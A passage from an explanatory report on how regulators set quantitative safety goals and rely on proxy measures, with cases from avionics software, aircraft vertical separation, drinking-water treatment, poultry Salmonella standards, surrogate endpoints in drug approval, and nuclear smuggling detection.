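One objective is to trace every requirement to the code that implements it. Others set how much of the program the tests must exercise. At level C, the tests must run every statement. At level B, they must also make every decision come out both true and false. At level A, they must also show that each condition within a decision can change the outcome on its own. For example, if a program extends a flap when the speed is low and the lever is down, the tests must show that changing either condition alone changes whether the flap extends.

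DO-178C states that a level implies no failure rate. Engineers therefore can't treat level A as a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ in a safety calculation, although the table makes the two easy to equate. In the National Research Council's classification, the objectives are process measures.

The main evidence that these processes make aircraft safer is the service record of airliners. Investigators have rarely traced a crash to code that departed from its specification. But those aircraft also had backup systems and trained crews, and no airline has flown level D software in a level A role for comparison. Nobody knows how much safer an aircraft is for meeting the seven objectives that level B adds to level C.

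DO-178C also leaves a gap when the requirements themselves are unsafe, because most of its objectives concern whether the software matches them. In 2018 and 2019, two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed and killed 346 people after a flight-control function repeatedly pushed the nose down in response to a faulty sensor. The software did what its specification called for. Boeing had rated an unintended activation as only "major" in normal flight because it assumed pilots would correct it within seconds. The ban on single failures didn't apply at that rating, so the function could depend on one sensor. The severity rating comes first and determines the probability limit, the redundancy and the software level, so rating a failure too low relaxes all three.

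Congress responded in 2020 by telling the FAA to emphasise documenting failure modes and pilots' response times, which the 2024 guide does. But the FAA still considers it infeasible to calculate the probability of crew errors. If pilots can recognise the warning and the required action isn't too much work, analysts may assume that they respond correctly.

### A thousand feet between aircraft

Air traffic planners had to set a limit on altitude error, which they could measure on every aircraft. Altimeters work by air pressure and become less accurate higher up, so from 1960 aircraft above about 29,000 feet had to stay 2,000 feet apart vertically, twice the distance required below. When fuel prices rose in the 1970s, airlines wanted more flight levels at high altitudes, where aircraft burn less fuel, and several countries studied whether 1,000 feet would be safe there too. The *Manual on a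 300 m (1 000 ft) Vertical Separation Minimum* (2012), published by ICAO, the United Nations' aviation agency, sets out the result.

The countries first had to set a tolerable collision rate. Most projected historical accident data forward to about 2000 and divided the risk among its causes. Their answers ranged from 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁹ fatal accidents per flight hour, and they settled on 2.5 × 10⁻⁹ for collisions caused by errors in keeping altitude.

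They then modelled how such a collision happens. Two aircraft must pass each other on the same route at neighbouring levels, they must overlap sideways, and they must have lost their vertical separation. The planners assumed that an aircraft passes 2.5 others an hour in the opposite direction. They also assumed that aircraft stray from the centre of the route with a standard deviation of 550 metres, which makes two of them overlap sideways in 5.8% of passings. That gives 2.5 × 0.058 = 0.145 passings per hour in which only altitude keeps the aircraft apart. The division has the same form as the one for core damage:

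2.5 × 10⁻⁹ ÷ 0.145 ≈ 1.7 × 10⁻⁸

The result is the highest acceptable probability that two aircraft 1,000 feet apart on paper are in fact at the same height. ICAO converted it into limits on how often individual aircraft may be at the wrong altitude:

- by more than 300 feet: less than 2 in 1,000
- by more than 500 feet: less than 3.5 in a million
- by more than 650 feet: less than 1.6 in 10 million
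- by 950 to 1,050 feet: less than 1.7 in 100 million

The last limit equals the overlap probability because either aircraft could stray, which doubles the chance of an overlap, but only half of such errors are towards the other aircraft.

Confirming the first limit with 95% confidence would take about 1,500 independent measurements without a large error, and confirming the last would take about 180 million. Monitoring agencies therefore measure ordinary errors with ground stations and GPS units, then fit a curve to estimate how often the rare large ones occur. Butler and Finelli distrusted this kind of extrapolation for software, but the agencies have a better case for it because they can monitor the errors of a whole fleet and remove the worst performers. ICAO classes an aircraft as non-compliant if its total error reaches 300 feet or its altimeter error reaches 245 feet, and mechanics can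 repair an altimeter long before it endangers anyone.

The North Atlantic adopted the shorter distance on 27 March 1997, and the rest of the world followed. But the model covered only aircraft that controllers had correctly placed at different heights. After studying operational errors, planners for the North Atlantic decided that mistakes by crews and controllers deserved at least as much attention as faulty equipment. They added a limit of 5 × 10⁻⁹ fatal accidents per flight hour for lost vertical separation from any cause. The need for this broader limit was clear in 2006, when controllers left a Boeing 737 and a business jet at the same altitude, 37,000 feet, over Brazil. Both aircraft were holding that altitude accurately when they collided head-on, killing all 154 people in the 737.

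More accurate navigation can increase the risk of collision. If aircraft followed the centre of their route to within 90 metres instead of 550, the sideways overlap would rise from 5.8% to roughly a third of passings. The original conditional probability was accurate for its time, but better equipment changed it. To stay within the figure of 0.145 with the higher overlap, an aircraft would have to meet oncoming traffic less than once every two hours. ICAO's manual lets planners trade sideways overlap against the frequency of passings in this way, and crews on many ocean routes now deliberately fly a mile or two to the right of the centre line.

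### Treating water that nobody can test

Cryptosporidium is a parasite that causes severe diarrhoea and can kill people with weak immune systems. It spreads through water as an oocyst, a tiny capsule that survives ordinary chlorination. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) normally sets a maximum level for a contaminant in tap water. Where measuring the contaminant isn't economically or technically feasible, the Safe Drinking Water Act allows the agency to require a treatment technique instead.

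An illustrative calculation shows why Cryptosporidium qualifies. The tolerable risk in this example is one infection per 10,000 people a year, a benchmark the EPA used when it wrote its first rules for treating river and lake water in the 1980s. Suppose each oocyst has a 9% chance of infecting the person who swallows it, people drink one litre of unboiled tap water a day, and the river supplying the plant contains 0.1 oocysts per litre.

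10⁻⁴ infections a year ÷ 365 = 2.7 × 10⁻⁷ infections a day

2.7 × 10⁻⁷ ÷ 0.09 = 3.0 × 10⁻⁶ oocysts per litre of tap water

0.1 ÷ (3.0 × 10⁻⁶) ≈ 33,000

The tap water may contain at most one oocyst in about 330,000 litres. To show with 95% confidence that the water meets this limit, a laboratory would have to filter about a million litres and find no oocysts. The river water contains on average one oocyst in ten litres, so a series of ordinary samples gives a usable estimate. The regulator can therefore measure the untreated water and require the plant to reduce the number of oocysts by a factor of 33,000.

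Engineers express these factors as log removal, the number of tenfold reductions. Removing 90% of the oocysts is one log, removing 99% is two, and a factor of 33,000 is about 4.5. The unit is convenient because logs from successive treatments add up. A filter that achieves 3 logs and an ultraviolet lamp that achieves 1.5 together achieve 4.5, as long as the oocysts that pass through the filter are no harder to kill than the rest.

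The EPA's 2006 rule sorts plants into four groups by the average number of oocysts in their raw water and requires more treatment of the more contaminated groups. A conventional filtration plant with 0.1 oocysts per litre needs at least 4 logs of treatment in total. On the assumptions above, that minimum would leave a risk of 3.3 infections per 10,000 people a year, about three times the benchmark. The true risk is probably lower because some oocysts are dead or belong to species that seldom infect people.

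The choice of infectivity figure changes the required removal by more than the difference between 4 and 4.5 logs, so a target stated to half a log is much more precise than the data behind it. In experiments on volunteers in the 1990s, the dose that infected half of them ranged from about nine oocysts for one strain to more than 1,000 for another. Converting those doses into a risk per oocyst and repeating the calculation gives a required removal of 4.4 logs for the most infectious strain and 2.4 for the least.

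Operators can't count the oocysts leaving the plant every day either, so they monitor turbidity, the cloudiness of the filtered water, as a proxy for the filter's performance, which is a proxy for infections. In 1993, turbidity rose at one of Milwaukee's two treatment plants, and Cryptosporidium made an estimated 403,000 people ill. The city's water had met the standards then in force. The EPA later tightened its turbidity limits and added requirements for Cryptosporidium.

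Averages can hide such failures. Suppose a plant achieves 4.5 logs on 99 days out of 100 but only 2.5 on the other day. About as many oocysts get through on that one day as on the other 99 together, so the annual risk doubles. A heavy storm can cause such a day by washing more oocysts into the river just as mud makes the filters harder to run.

No one knows whether the rules have achieved the tolerable risk. The EPA estimated that its 2006 rule would prevent between about 89,000 and nearly 1.5 million illnesses a year, and health officials can't narrow that range by counting stomach infections whose source is unknown.

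### Cleaner chicken and as much illness

Officials can count both the harm from Salmonella and a proxy for it, contamination of raw poultry. The bacterium infects more than a million Americans a year, and laboratories can easily detect it on the meat. Since 1996, the Food Safety and Inspection Service (FSIS), part of the US Department of Agriculture (USDA), has limited the share of a plant's samples that may contain any Salmonella. It now counts positive samples over a moving 52-week period, publishes each plant's category and examines plants that exceed the limit.

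FSIS's *Salmonella Framework for Raw Poultry Products* (2024) reports that the agency's standards have reduced the proportion of contaminated products, a proxy for harm, but have not yet had an observable effect on illness. The agency's estimate of *Salmonella* infections from all sources has stayed above 1.3 million a year for two decades. The United States missed its reduction targets for 2010 and 2020, and would need to cut infections by 25% to meet its 2030 target.

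One explanation is that a test for presence doesn't measure the dose. A package with one bacterium counts the same as a package with a thousand, although FSIS's *Proposed Regulatory Framework to Reduce Salmonella Illnesses Attributable to Poultry* acknowledges that the heavily contaminated product is more likely to make someone ill. If 18 of 100 packages carry one bacterium each and two carry 1,000 each, cleaning up ten of the lightly contaminated ones would halve the share of positive samples, from 20% to 10%, but reduce the number of bacteria reaching kitchens by only 0.5%.

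Salmonella serotypes, which are distinguished by the molecules on the bacterium's surface, also differ greatly in how often they make people ill. The serotype Kentucky is common on American chicken but causes few human infections. A plant that eliminated it could report much less Salmonella while preventing almost no illness.

A less discouraging explanation is that poultry may cause too small a share of infections for a real improvement to show in the national total. FSIS's *USDA Proposes New Policy to Reduce Salmonella in Raw Poultry Products* attributes 125,000 illnesses a year to chicken and almost 43,000 to turkey, together about 13% of the 1.3 million total. Halving them would lower the total by about 6%, and eliminating them would achieve about half of the 25% cut. Other estimates of poultry's share are higher. Consumer Reports, a consumer organisation, puts it at nearly a fifth of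 all infections, and PolicyRisk's *USDA Admits Defeat on Chicken Safety, Asks for Help* (2025) cites an FSIS figure of roughly a quarter of the infections that come from food. If infections from poultry have risen steadily over the past decade, as Consumer Reports also says, poultry's small share can't be the main explanation.

FSIS's 2024 proposal would have replaced the old proxy with one that accounted for dose and serotype. Raw chicken and ground turkey would have been unfit for sale if a sample contained at least 10 colony-forming units of Salmonella per gram or millilitre (roughly 10 living bacteria) and any detectable amount of a listed serotype. The list for chicken had three serotypes, including Enteritidis and Typhimurium. FSIS planned to review the lists at least every three to five years because the serotypes that cause illness change over time.

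Since a sample had to meet both conditions to fail, the standard would still have been a rough proxy. Chicken with nine units of Enteritidis per gram would have passed, as would chicken with 10,000 units of Kentucky alone. FSIS expected modest results, estimating $20.5 million a year in benefits against $16.4 million in costs to the industry.

The agency received 7,089 comments, including 1,415 unique letters (Food Safety Tech, *USDA FSIS Withdraws Proposed Salmonella Framework for Raw Poultry Products*), and withdrew the proposal in April 2025. *FSIS withdraws proposed Salmonella Framework* (Super, 2025) quotes the agency as saying that its legal authority and the choice of levels and serotypes were among the most contested points. *Nearly 19 Million Eggs Recalled Over Salmonella* (International Business Times UK, 2026) reports that the USDA also cited significant burdens on businesses and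 consumers, and that the National Chicken Council saw no meaningful public health benefit. The agency's own estimate of the net benefit was small, which gives that objection some support. Sandra Eskin, a former USDA official who had worked on the proposal, called the withdrawal a mistake and feared that illnesses would not fall soon enough.

FSIS has also delayed a narrower measure. In May 2024, it declared breaded, stuffed raw chicken unfit for sale if the chicken contained one colony-forming unit of Salmonella per gram. It was due to start testing on 3 November 2025 but did not (FSIS, 2025). On 14 January 2026, the agency held a public meeting to collect ideas for a new strategy. The subjects included better use of data and refined performance standards, according to Poultry Producer's *USDA Plans New Path Forward on Salmonella Reduction in Poultry*. When FSIS withdrew the 2024 proposal,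 it promised only to evaluate whether to update the existing standards (FSIS, *Special Alert*, 2025). Those standards rate a plant by how many of its samples contain any Salmonella.

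## When does a medical stand-in measure predict patients' outcomes?

American poultry plants reduced Salmonella contamination without any visible drop in infections. Medical researchers can study cases where a proxy improves but the outcome doesn't more closely than food inspectors can, because they can assign a treatment at random and then measure both the proxy and the patients' outcomes. They call such a proxy a surrogate endpoint. It replaces a clinical endpoint, which directly measures how patients feel, function or survive.

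Blood pressure is a surrogate that predicts patients' outcomes. Lowering it brings a patient no immediate benefit, but large trials have shown that doing so prevents heart attacks and strokes. *Surrogate endpoints* (Ellenberg, 1993) explains that the makers of a new blood-pressure drug therefore only have to show that it lowers blood pressure.

Regulators need to know whether a treatment that changes the surrogate also changes the outcome, and by how much. A correlation between the two isn't enough to show this. People with grey hair die sooner than people with brown hair, for example, but dyeing their hair doesn't prolong their lives.

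### Prentice's criteria

In 1989 the biostatistician Ross Prentice proposed a formal definition, under which a surrogate is valid if a test of whether the treatment affects the surrogate is also a valid test of whether the treatment affects the true outcome. *Carotid intimal-media thickness as a surrogate for cardiovascular disease events* lists his four criteria. In these criteria, Z is the treatment, S is the surrogate, T is the outcome, and f(T | S) is the distribution of outcomes among patients with a given value of S.

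- The treatment affects the outcome: f(T | Z) ≠ f(T)
- The treatment affects the surrogate: f(S | Z) ≠ f(S)
- The surrogate predicts the outcome: f(T | S) ≠ f(T)
- Once the surrogate is known, the treatment makes no further difference to the outcome: f(T | S, Z) = f(T | S)

If blood pressure met the last condition perfectly, two groups with the same blood pressure would have the same risk of a stroke, even if only one of them took the drug.

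Researchers can establish the first three conditions with ordinary significance tests. The last requires that an effect be absent, and failing to find an effect doesn't prove this, though researchers often proceed as if it did. *Potential surrogate endpoints for overall survival in locoregionally advanced nasopharyngeal carcinoma*, an analysis of a single cancer trial, treats the condition as met because the remaining effect of treatment on five-year survival was not significant. Suppose that 200 treated and 200 untreated patients have the same surrogate value, and that 20% of one group and 26% of the other die. A difference of six percentage points could matter a great deal to patients, but it isn't statistically significant in groups of this size (p ≈ 0.15). A surrogate therefore passes this test more easily in a small study than in a large one.

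Even in a larger study, comparing treated and untreated patients who have the same surrogate result can be unfair. Random assignment makes the two groups alike at the start, but doctors measure the surrogate after the treatment has affected it. Suppose a drug shrinks most tumours. Untreated patients whose tumours shrink anyway are probably unusually healthy, while the treated patients with shrunken tumours include many ordinary ones. The better health of the untreated patients could then hide a further benefit of the drug. *Bayesian meta‐analytical methods to incorporate multiple surrogate endpoints in drug development process* points out that, because the surrogate and the outcome can share causes in this way, a surrogate can satisfy the last condition even if the treatment's effects on the two are not causally linked.

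The condition is also very strict, because the surrogate has to account for the treatment's entire effect. *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* calls this "a very high, and probably unrealistic standard". A surrogate that meets it for one drug may not meet it for another. But the condition identifies the main danger, that a treatment may affect the outcome in ways the surrogate doesn't capture.

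### The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial

In the 1980s, cardiologists knew that heart-attack survivors with frequent premature beats (extra contractions that start in the heart's lower chambers) were more likely to die suddenly. This was true even after allowing for how well the heart pumped. Several drugs suppressed the extra beats, and many doctors expected these drugs to save lives.

The US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute sponsored the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) to find out. According to its registry entry, Veeva's *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST)*, 27 centres began enrolling patients in June 1987 and planned to include 4,400. The patients had survived a heart attack and had at least six premature beats an hour, but few or no symptoms from them. Doctors first tried encainide, flecainide or moricizine on each patient and counted the premature beats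 with a portable recorder. Patients entered the main trial only if a drug suppressed these beats. The investigators then randomly assigned them to that drug or a placebo, and neither patients nor doctors knew who received which.

This selection favoured the drugs, because everyone in the comparison had already responded well to one. By 30 March 1989, 1,727 of 2,309 patients had reached the main trial. After an average of ten months, the *Preliminary report* (1989) gave these results for two of the drugs:

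| | Encainide or flecainide | Placebo |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 730 | 725 |
| Deaths from irregular heartbeat, and non-fatal cardiac arrests | 33 (4.5%) | 9 (1.2%) |
| Deaths from any cause | 56 (7.7%) | 22 (3.0%) |

The drugs had suppressed the extra beats but multiplied the death rate by about 2.5, and the investigators stopped this part of the trial in April 1989. *Final Report CAST Study*, in NEJM Journal Watch, gives the final count as 63 deaths among 755 patients on the drugs and 26 among 743 on placebo. Irregular heartbeats killed 43 of the patients on the drugs and 16 of those on placebo. Fainting, non-lethal rhythm disturbances and new heart attacks were about equally common in both groups, so those measures would not have revealed the danger either. The investigators never established how the drugs killed patients, but they may have made a fatal rhythm more likely when the heart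 muscle ran short of blood.

The trial continued with moricizine as CAST-II, in patients with weaker hearts. Its opening phase now also had an untreated or placebo group, which exposed a harm that the original design could have missed. Within two weeks, 17 of 665 patients starting the drug died or had a cardiac arrest, compared with 3 of 660 without it. The investigators ended this trial early as well. The American College of Cardiology's *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial II* (2010) reports 49 deaths or cardiac arrests from irregular heartbeats on moricizine and 42 on placebo in the long-term phase, a difference that chance could easily explain.

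*Consequences of the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (Maloney, 1989) cites the manufacturers' estimate that more than 200,000 Americans were taking encainide or flecainide when the first results came out. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had approved the drugs for life-threatening rhythms and for milder ones with symptoms, but doctors also prescribed them widely to suppress extra beats that seemed harmless. Nobody knows how many of these people resembled the trial's patients. If a quarter did, the trial's excess death rate would mean about 2,300 additional deaths among them in ten months.

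Maloney notes that beta blockers, an older class of heart drug, did improve survival in such patients, but apparently not by suppressing the extra beats. A regulator who judged drugs by whether they suppressed extra beats could have approved the harmful drugs and rejected beta blockers.

### The surrogate paradox in numbers

Statisticians call it a surrogate paradox when a treatment improves the surrogate and a better surrogate is associated with a better outcome, but the treatment makes the outcome worse. *Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk* uses the heart drugs as its example. An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen even if the surrogate is a real cause of death.

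Suppose that 6% of patients with frequent extra heartbeats die within a year, compared with 3% of patients without them, and that the extra beats cause the difference. Of 1,000 untreated patients, 800 have frequent extra beats. A drug reduces that number to 100. If it did nothing else, deaths would fall from 54 to 33. But the drug also triggers a different, fatal rhythm in 5% of patients who take it.

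| | 1,000 patients without the drug | 1,000 patients with the drug |
|---|---|---|
| Frequent extra beats | 800 patients, 48 deaths (6%) | 100 patients, 11 deaths (11%) |
| Few extra beats | 200 patients, 6 deaths (3%) | 900 patients, 72 deaths (8%) |
| All patients | 54 deaths | 83 deaths |

In both groups, patients with few extra beats are less likely to die, so a doctor looking at either group alone would conclude that suppressing the beats helps patients. The drug suppresses them, but total deaths rise by 29. Prentice's last condition fails because patients with few extra beats have a 3% risk of death without the drug and an 8% risk with it.

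The second path can also cause a smaller error. If the drug directly killed only 1% of patients, 43 of every 1,000 patients would die. The drug would then save 11 lives per 1,000, about half of the 21 that the surrogate predicts.

### Learning from many trials

Trial-level validation avoids the problem of isolating the surrogate's role within one trial by treating each trial as a single data point. Let αᵢ be the treatment's effect on the surrogate in trial i, and βᵢ its effect on the outcome. Statisticians then fit a line through the trials:

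βᵢ = a + b × αᵢ + error

The trial-level R² is the share of the variation in βᵢ that this line accounts for. It ranges from 0, where the effect on the surrogate would not help predict the effect on the outcome, to 1, where it would predict it exactly.

The line can also provide something close to an intermediate goal. Suppose past trials suggest that cancer drugs reduce the death rate by half as much as they reduce the rate at which the disease worsens, give or take 15 percentage points. A drug that slows worsening by 20% should reduce the death rate by 10%, but the plausible range runs from a 5% increase to a 25% reduction. We can confidently expect a drug to reduce deaths only if it slows worsening by more than 30%. Statisticians call this minimum the surrogate threshold effect.

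Buyse, Saad and colleagues (2022), in *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis*, give R² values for several cancers:

| Surrogate and outcome | Trials | Patients | Trial-level R² (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer before surgery: no cancer left after drug treatment → time without recurrence, progression or death | 12 | 11,955 | 0.03 (0 to 0.25) |
| HER2-positive breast cancer after surgery: disease-free survival → overall survival | 8 | 21,480 | 0.85 (0.67 to 1.00) |
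| Advanced colorectal cancer, earlier trials: progression-free survival → overall survival | 10 | 1,744 | 0.98 (0.88 to 1.00) |
| Advanced colorectal cancer, later trials: the same measures | 22 | 16,762 | 0.46 (0.24 to 0.68) |

In the first row, the surrogate predicts individual patients' outcomes well. Patients with no cancer left had recurrence, progression or death at less than half the rate of the others. But knowing that a drug had produced more of these complete responses barely helped predict whether it would keep patients free of the disease for longer. One possible explanation is that patients with less aggressive tumours do well on both measures. Buyse and colleagues put more weight on later treatment. If doctors give extra treatment to patients who still have cancer after the first drug, those patients partly catch up, and the better drug's advantage shrinks.

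The HER2 result is much more encouraging, although it excludes one outlying trial. A good surrogate can also save years of waiting, since it takes about six years for 20% of these patients to relapse or die, but about 13 years for 20% to die.

The relationship between a stand-in measure and patients' outcomes can weaken as medicine improves. Progression-free survival is the time until a cancer grows or the patient dies. In the earlier colorectal trials, patients had few other drugs available once their cancer grew. Later patients had more, so delaying the first growth had less effect on how long they lived. Air traffic planners had a similar problem when more accurate navigation changed the probabilities on which their collision limit was based.

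Trial-level validation requires several randomised trials that measured both the surrogate and the outcome, and preferably the records of every patient, which usually belong to different companies and research groups. Even a dozen trials may leave a wide interval around R². A drug with a new mechanism may also have side effects that none of the older drugs had, so the fitted line might not apply to it. The method also cannot be used when nobody can observe the outcome, as with a large release from a new reactor design or an attack by someone who had help from an AI model.

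### Approval before proof

Patients with a fatal disease may die before that much evidence is collected. In 1992, in response to the AIDS epidemic, the FDA introduced accelerated approval, which lets it approve a drug for a serious condition based on a surrogate that is "reasonably likely" to predict a clinical benefit. The company must then run a confirmatory trial, and the FDA can withdraw the approval if the trial doesn't confirm the benefit.

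In *Strengthening the FDA's Accelerated Approval Pathway*, a report for a US institute that assesses the value of drugs, Kaltenboeck, Ollendorf and Emond (2026) count 278 accelerated approvals by 2021. Half of them became full approvals, after a median of 3.2 years. Asianet Newsable's *Replimune's First Commercial Drug Arrives* cites a 2024 analysis of cancer drugs given accelerated approval between 2013 and 2017. Of those approvals, 63% had become full, 22% had been withdrawn and 15% were still unresolved after more than five years.

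Full approval doesn't always mean that patients live longer or better. According to Kaltenboeck and colleagues, some cancer drugs won accelerated approval on progression-free survival in those years and later won full approval, but a third of these had failed to show an improvement in survival or quality of life. If that fraction applied to every accelerated approval that became a full one, only about 42% of the original approvals would have led to a demonstrated improvement in either.

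Confirmatory trials have also been slow. In 2022 government inspectors found that 35 of the 104 drugs with unfinished trials had missed their original completion dates. While a drug is on sale, the company has little reason to hurry, and patients have little reason to join a trial in which they might receive a placebo.

Congress changed the rules that year. The FDA can now require a confirmatory trial to be underway before it approves a drug, companies must report progress every 180 days, and the agency can withdraw approvals through a faster procedure. In draft guidance from January 2025, the FDA said it "generally intends" to require that confirmatory trials be underway before approval, according to Gibson Dunn's *FDA to Require Confirmatory Trials Be Underway Prior to Accelerated Approval* (2025). The guidance allowed exceptions, such as for some rare diseases.

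The FDA withdrew six cancer approvals between 1999 and 2021 and has withdrawn 25 since. The average time from approval to withdrawal fell from 9.5 years up to 2013 to 3.2 years in 2014–2024. If those periods refer to the date of approval, these averages overstate the improvement, because recent approvals that will be withdrawn after ten years are not included yet.

### What early access gains and costs

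Accelerated approval brought patients early HIV drugs and imatinib, which transformed the treatment of a form of leukaemia. Kaltenboeck and colleagues cite an estimate that early access to cancer drugs had added 263,000 years of life among 911,000 patients by 2022, or about three and a half months per patient on average. The National Pharmaceutical Council, whose members include large drug companies, argues that the pathway is "largely working as intended", according to Newsmax's *Report Calls for More Scrutiny in FDA Drug Approvals* (2026).

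The critics' best examples involve surrogates that were weak from the start. In 2016 the FDA approved Exondys 51 for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, a disease in which boys' muscles lack the protein dystrophin. Patients with a milder form of the disease typically have 10% to 50% of the normal amount, and key FDA staff thought a drug would have to raise dystrophin to at least 10%. Exondys 51 produced less than 1%. Its manufacturer has still not confirmed a benefit. In November 2025 it published trials of two similar drugs, and after 96 weeks the treated patients were not significantly better at climbing stairs than those on placebo.

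A surrogate chosen to predict benefit may also fail to capture a treatment's harms. The FDA granted Avastin accelerated approval for advanced breast cancer in 2008 because the drug delayed the cancer's growth. Later trials did not show that patients lived longer, and Kaltenboeck and colleagues attribute this partly to deaths from the treatment. The FDA withdrew that approval in 2011.

How much uncertainty is acceptable depends on what patients stand to lose. Suppose 42% of drugs help and the other 58% all do some harm, which is more pessimistic than the data require. The total benefit of early access then equals the total harm if the average benefit is 1.4 times the average harm. A promising drug for an otherwise untreatable cancer might easily meet that condition. Encainide was a much worse risk for the CAST patients, who had few symptoms and 97% of whom survived the ten months on placebo.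 This supports the rule that restricts accelerated approval to serious conditions with few alternatives.

The FDA applies no such restriction to many other decisions based on surrogates. RAPS's *Researchers concerned by underutilization of accelerated approval in oncology* describes a study of two decades of approvals for adult cancer drugs. Most were regular approvals that extended a drug to new uses based on surrogates, so they lacked accelerated approval's requirement to confirm the benefit.

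### FDA decisions in 2026

In January 2026 the FDA proposed accepting a new surrogate for multiple myeloma, a blood cancer. The surrogate is whether any cancer remains after treatment, measured by a test that can detect one tumour cell among 100,000 normal ones. Newly diagnosed patients now typically live seven to ten years, so survival takes a long time to measure. Fierce Biotech's *FDA outlines draft policy on MRD, complete response for accelerated approvals* reports that two meta-analyses, which pool data from many trials, had linked the test to progression-free survival, the time patients live without their disease getting worse. Progression-free survival is itself a surrogate, so regulators still have to make a second inference, from progression-free survival to longer life.

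FDA draft guidance from June 2026 gives companies more scope to prove a drug's effectiveness with one good trial plus supporting evidence, where the agency traditionally expected two trials. The draft does not explicitly make a single trial the default, according to Mondaq's *FDA Emphasizes Totality-of-the-evidence Approach In Revised “substantial Evidence” Draft Guidance* (2026). In a 2025 draft, the FDA prefers overall survival as the main measure in cancer trials where feasible. If a company uses a different measure, the FDA still wants it to plan a check on whether the drug shortens lives. Such a check revealed the harm in CAST.

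Two decisions later in the year show how much regulators still rely on judgement. On 4 September the FDA gave accelerated approval to camizestrant, a breast cancer drug, for patients in whom a blood test finds a mutation that makes their current treatment less effective. Los Angeles Times' *Camizestrant Approved on ESR1 Blood Test* (2026) reports that patients who switched to the drug went a median of 16.0 months before their cancer grew or they died, compared with 9.2 months for those who stayed on their existing treatment. But FDA reviewers noted that the trial hadn't tested whether switching when the blood test found the mutation was better than waiting until a scan showed growth. A patient who switches early might use up the drug's benefit sooner. The agency's outside advisers had voted 6 to 3 that the balance of benefit and risk was unfavourable.

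In November the FDA rejected ivonescimab, a lung cancer drug that had extended median progression-free survival from 4.4 to 6.8 months. International Business Times UK's *FDA Rejects Promising Lung Cancer Drug* (2026) presents the decision as a demand for proof of longer survival. BioSpace's *Ivonescimab’s changing fortunes and the future of NSCLC trial design* adds that the FDA considered the delay in progression modest in relation to the side effects and questioned whether the results applied to Americans, since 93% of the events behind the main result had occurred in China. The agency left open the possibility that a new trial could succeed on progression-free survival, so the decision wasn't a general rejection of that surrogate.

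### When nobody can run the human trial

Accelerated approval relies on a later trial in patients. For smallpox, anthrax or nerve gas, there are usually no patients to enrol, and deliberately exposing volunteers would be unethical. Since 2002, the FDA's Animal Rule has allowed the agency to approve drugs against such threats on the strength of animal studies, under four conditions:

- Scientists understand reasonably well how the agent causes harm and how the drug prevents it.
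- The drug works in more than one animal species whose response should predict the human one, or in a single species that is an especially well-understood model.
- The animal studies measure something clearly related to the benefit people need, usually survival or the prevention of serious illness.
- Data on how the drug behaves in animals and humans allow researchers to choose an effective human dose.

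The company must still test the drug's safety in people, and it must study the drug's effectiveness if an emergency makes that feasible and ethical. The FDA can't use the rule if human trials of effectiveness are possible. The main inference also differs from the one in accelerated approval, because the studies can measure survival itself but regulators have to infer from animals to people.

In 2018 the FDA used the rule to approve tecovirimat for smallpox, which vaccination had eradicated by 1980. Researchers infected monkeys with monkeypox and rabbits with rabbitpox, both closely related to smallpox. Most of the treated animals survived, while nearly all the untreated ones died. The researchers then chose a human dose that produced drug levels at least as high as those that had protected the animals, and tested its safety in 359 healthy volunteers.

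Outbreaks of mpox, the disease that the monkeypox virus causes in humans, later made a partial check possible. In a randomised trial of 597 patients in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, tecovirimat did not heal skin lesions faster than a placebo. This weakens the case for the drug but does not settle whether it works against smallpox. The monkeys had received a dose of virus that was almost always lethal, and their treatment began within days, whereas the patients often started treatment later in their illness. Smallpox killed about 30% of those who caught it, but fewer than 2% of the trial's patients died, so the trial could provide little evidence about whether the drug prevents deaths.

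## How are goals set when the harm depends on an adversary?

The goals described so far limit accidents, infections and side effects, which nobody causes on purpose. A terrorist chooses whether, where and how to attack, and can study the defences first, so past frequency is a poor guide to future attacks. Before September 2001, US airlines trained their crews to cooperate with hijackers, who had usually wanted money, a flight to another country or the release of prisoners. A count of past hijackings would have included none in which the hijackers flew an airliner into a building. The attacks then changed the odds of a hijacking succeeding, because passengers who expect to die have a strong reason to fight back, as those on the fourth aircraft did that same morning.

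An attacker who finds one route blocked can also take another. After US airports introduced metal detectors in 1973, hijackings fell, but the economists Walter Enders and Todd Sandler later found that other kinds of hostage-taking increased. Suppose border guards catch 80% of smugglers at official crossings and 20% of those who cross elsewhere. If half of the smugglers use each route, the guards catch 50% overall. If better equipment raises the rate at official crossings to 95%, the overall rate rises to 57.5%. But smugglers who know these rates cross elsewhere with or without the new equipment, so the guards still catch only 20% of them.

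Publishing a measure can give attackers this knowledge. FSIS can publish every poultry plant's Salmonella category without helping the bacteria, but a list of detection rates by border crossing would show smugglers where they are least likely to be detected. *The Global Nuclear Detection Architecture* (Shea, 2008), a briefing for the US Congress, gives the example of decoy radiation detectors, which may push smugglers onto riskier routes as long as nobody reveals which detectors are real.

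### A plan for catching nuclear smugglers

The Global Nuclear Detection Architecture was the US government's name for the sensors, communications and staff meant to find nuclear or radioactive material outside official control. Its 72 programmes, spread across several departments, cost more than $2.2 billion in 2006. The Domestic Nuclear Detection Office, part of the Department of Homeland Security, coordinated them. The agencies had to report their progress every year, but the attack they were trying to prevent had never happened.

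The office asked the National Research Council whether numerical measures could track progress towards the goals in its strategic plan, and how to evaluate the architecture as a whole. The Council's committee concluded in 2013 that outcome-based metrics were possible, but not under the existing plan. Many of the plan's objectives concentrated on processes and outputs and covered a single layer of the defence. Its high-level goals also had little connection to the detailed ones.

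To show that a better plan was feasible, the committee wrote a notional one with five goals. Metrics accompanied only some of the objectives:

| Goal | Example of an objective | Notional metric |
|---|---|---|
| Reduce the threat of an attack | Deter terrorists by showing that they would probably fail | Effectiveness of this deterrence |
| Reduce vulnerability | Detect material at the border | Probability of detecting an attempt to bring it in, at ports of entry and between them |
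| Reduce the consequences | Give early warning | Time from detection to alert |
| Reduce side effects | Limit the burden on trade | None given |
| Reduce costs | Lower capital and running costs | Total life-cycle cost |

The committee found even this example difficult to write, and conceded that not every metric in it was transparent, quantitative, reproducible and verifiable.

Separate metrics for ports of entry and for the routes between them are a good choice, because an improvement at the ports can't hide a weakness on the routes. Shea reports that the detection office considered the air, sea and land routes between official ports the largest gaps in its border defences.

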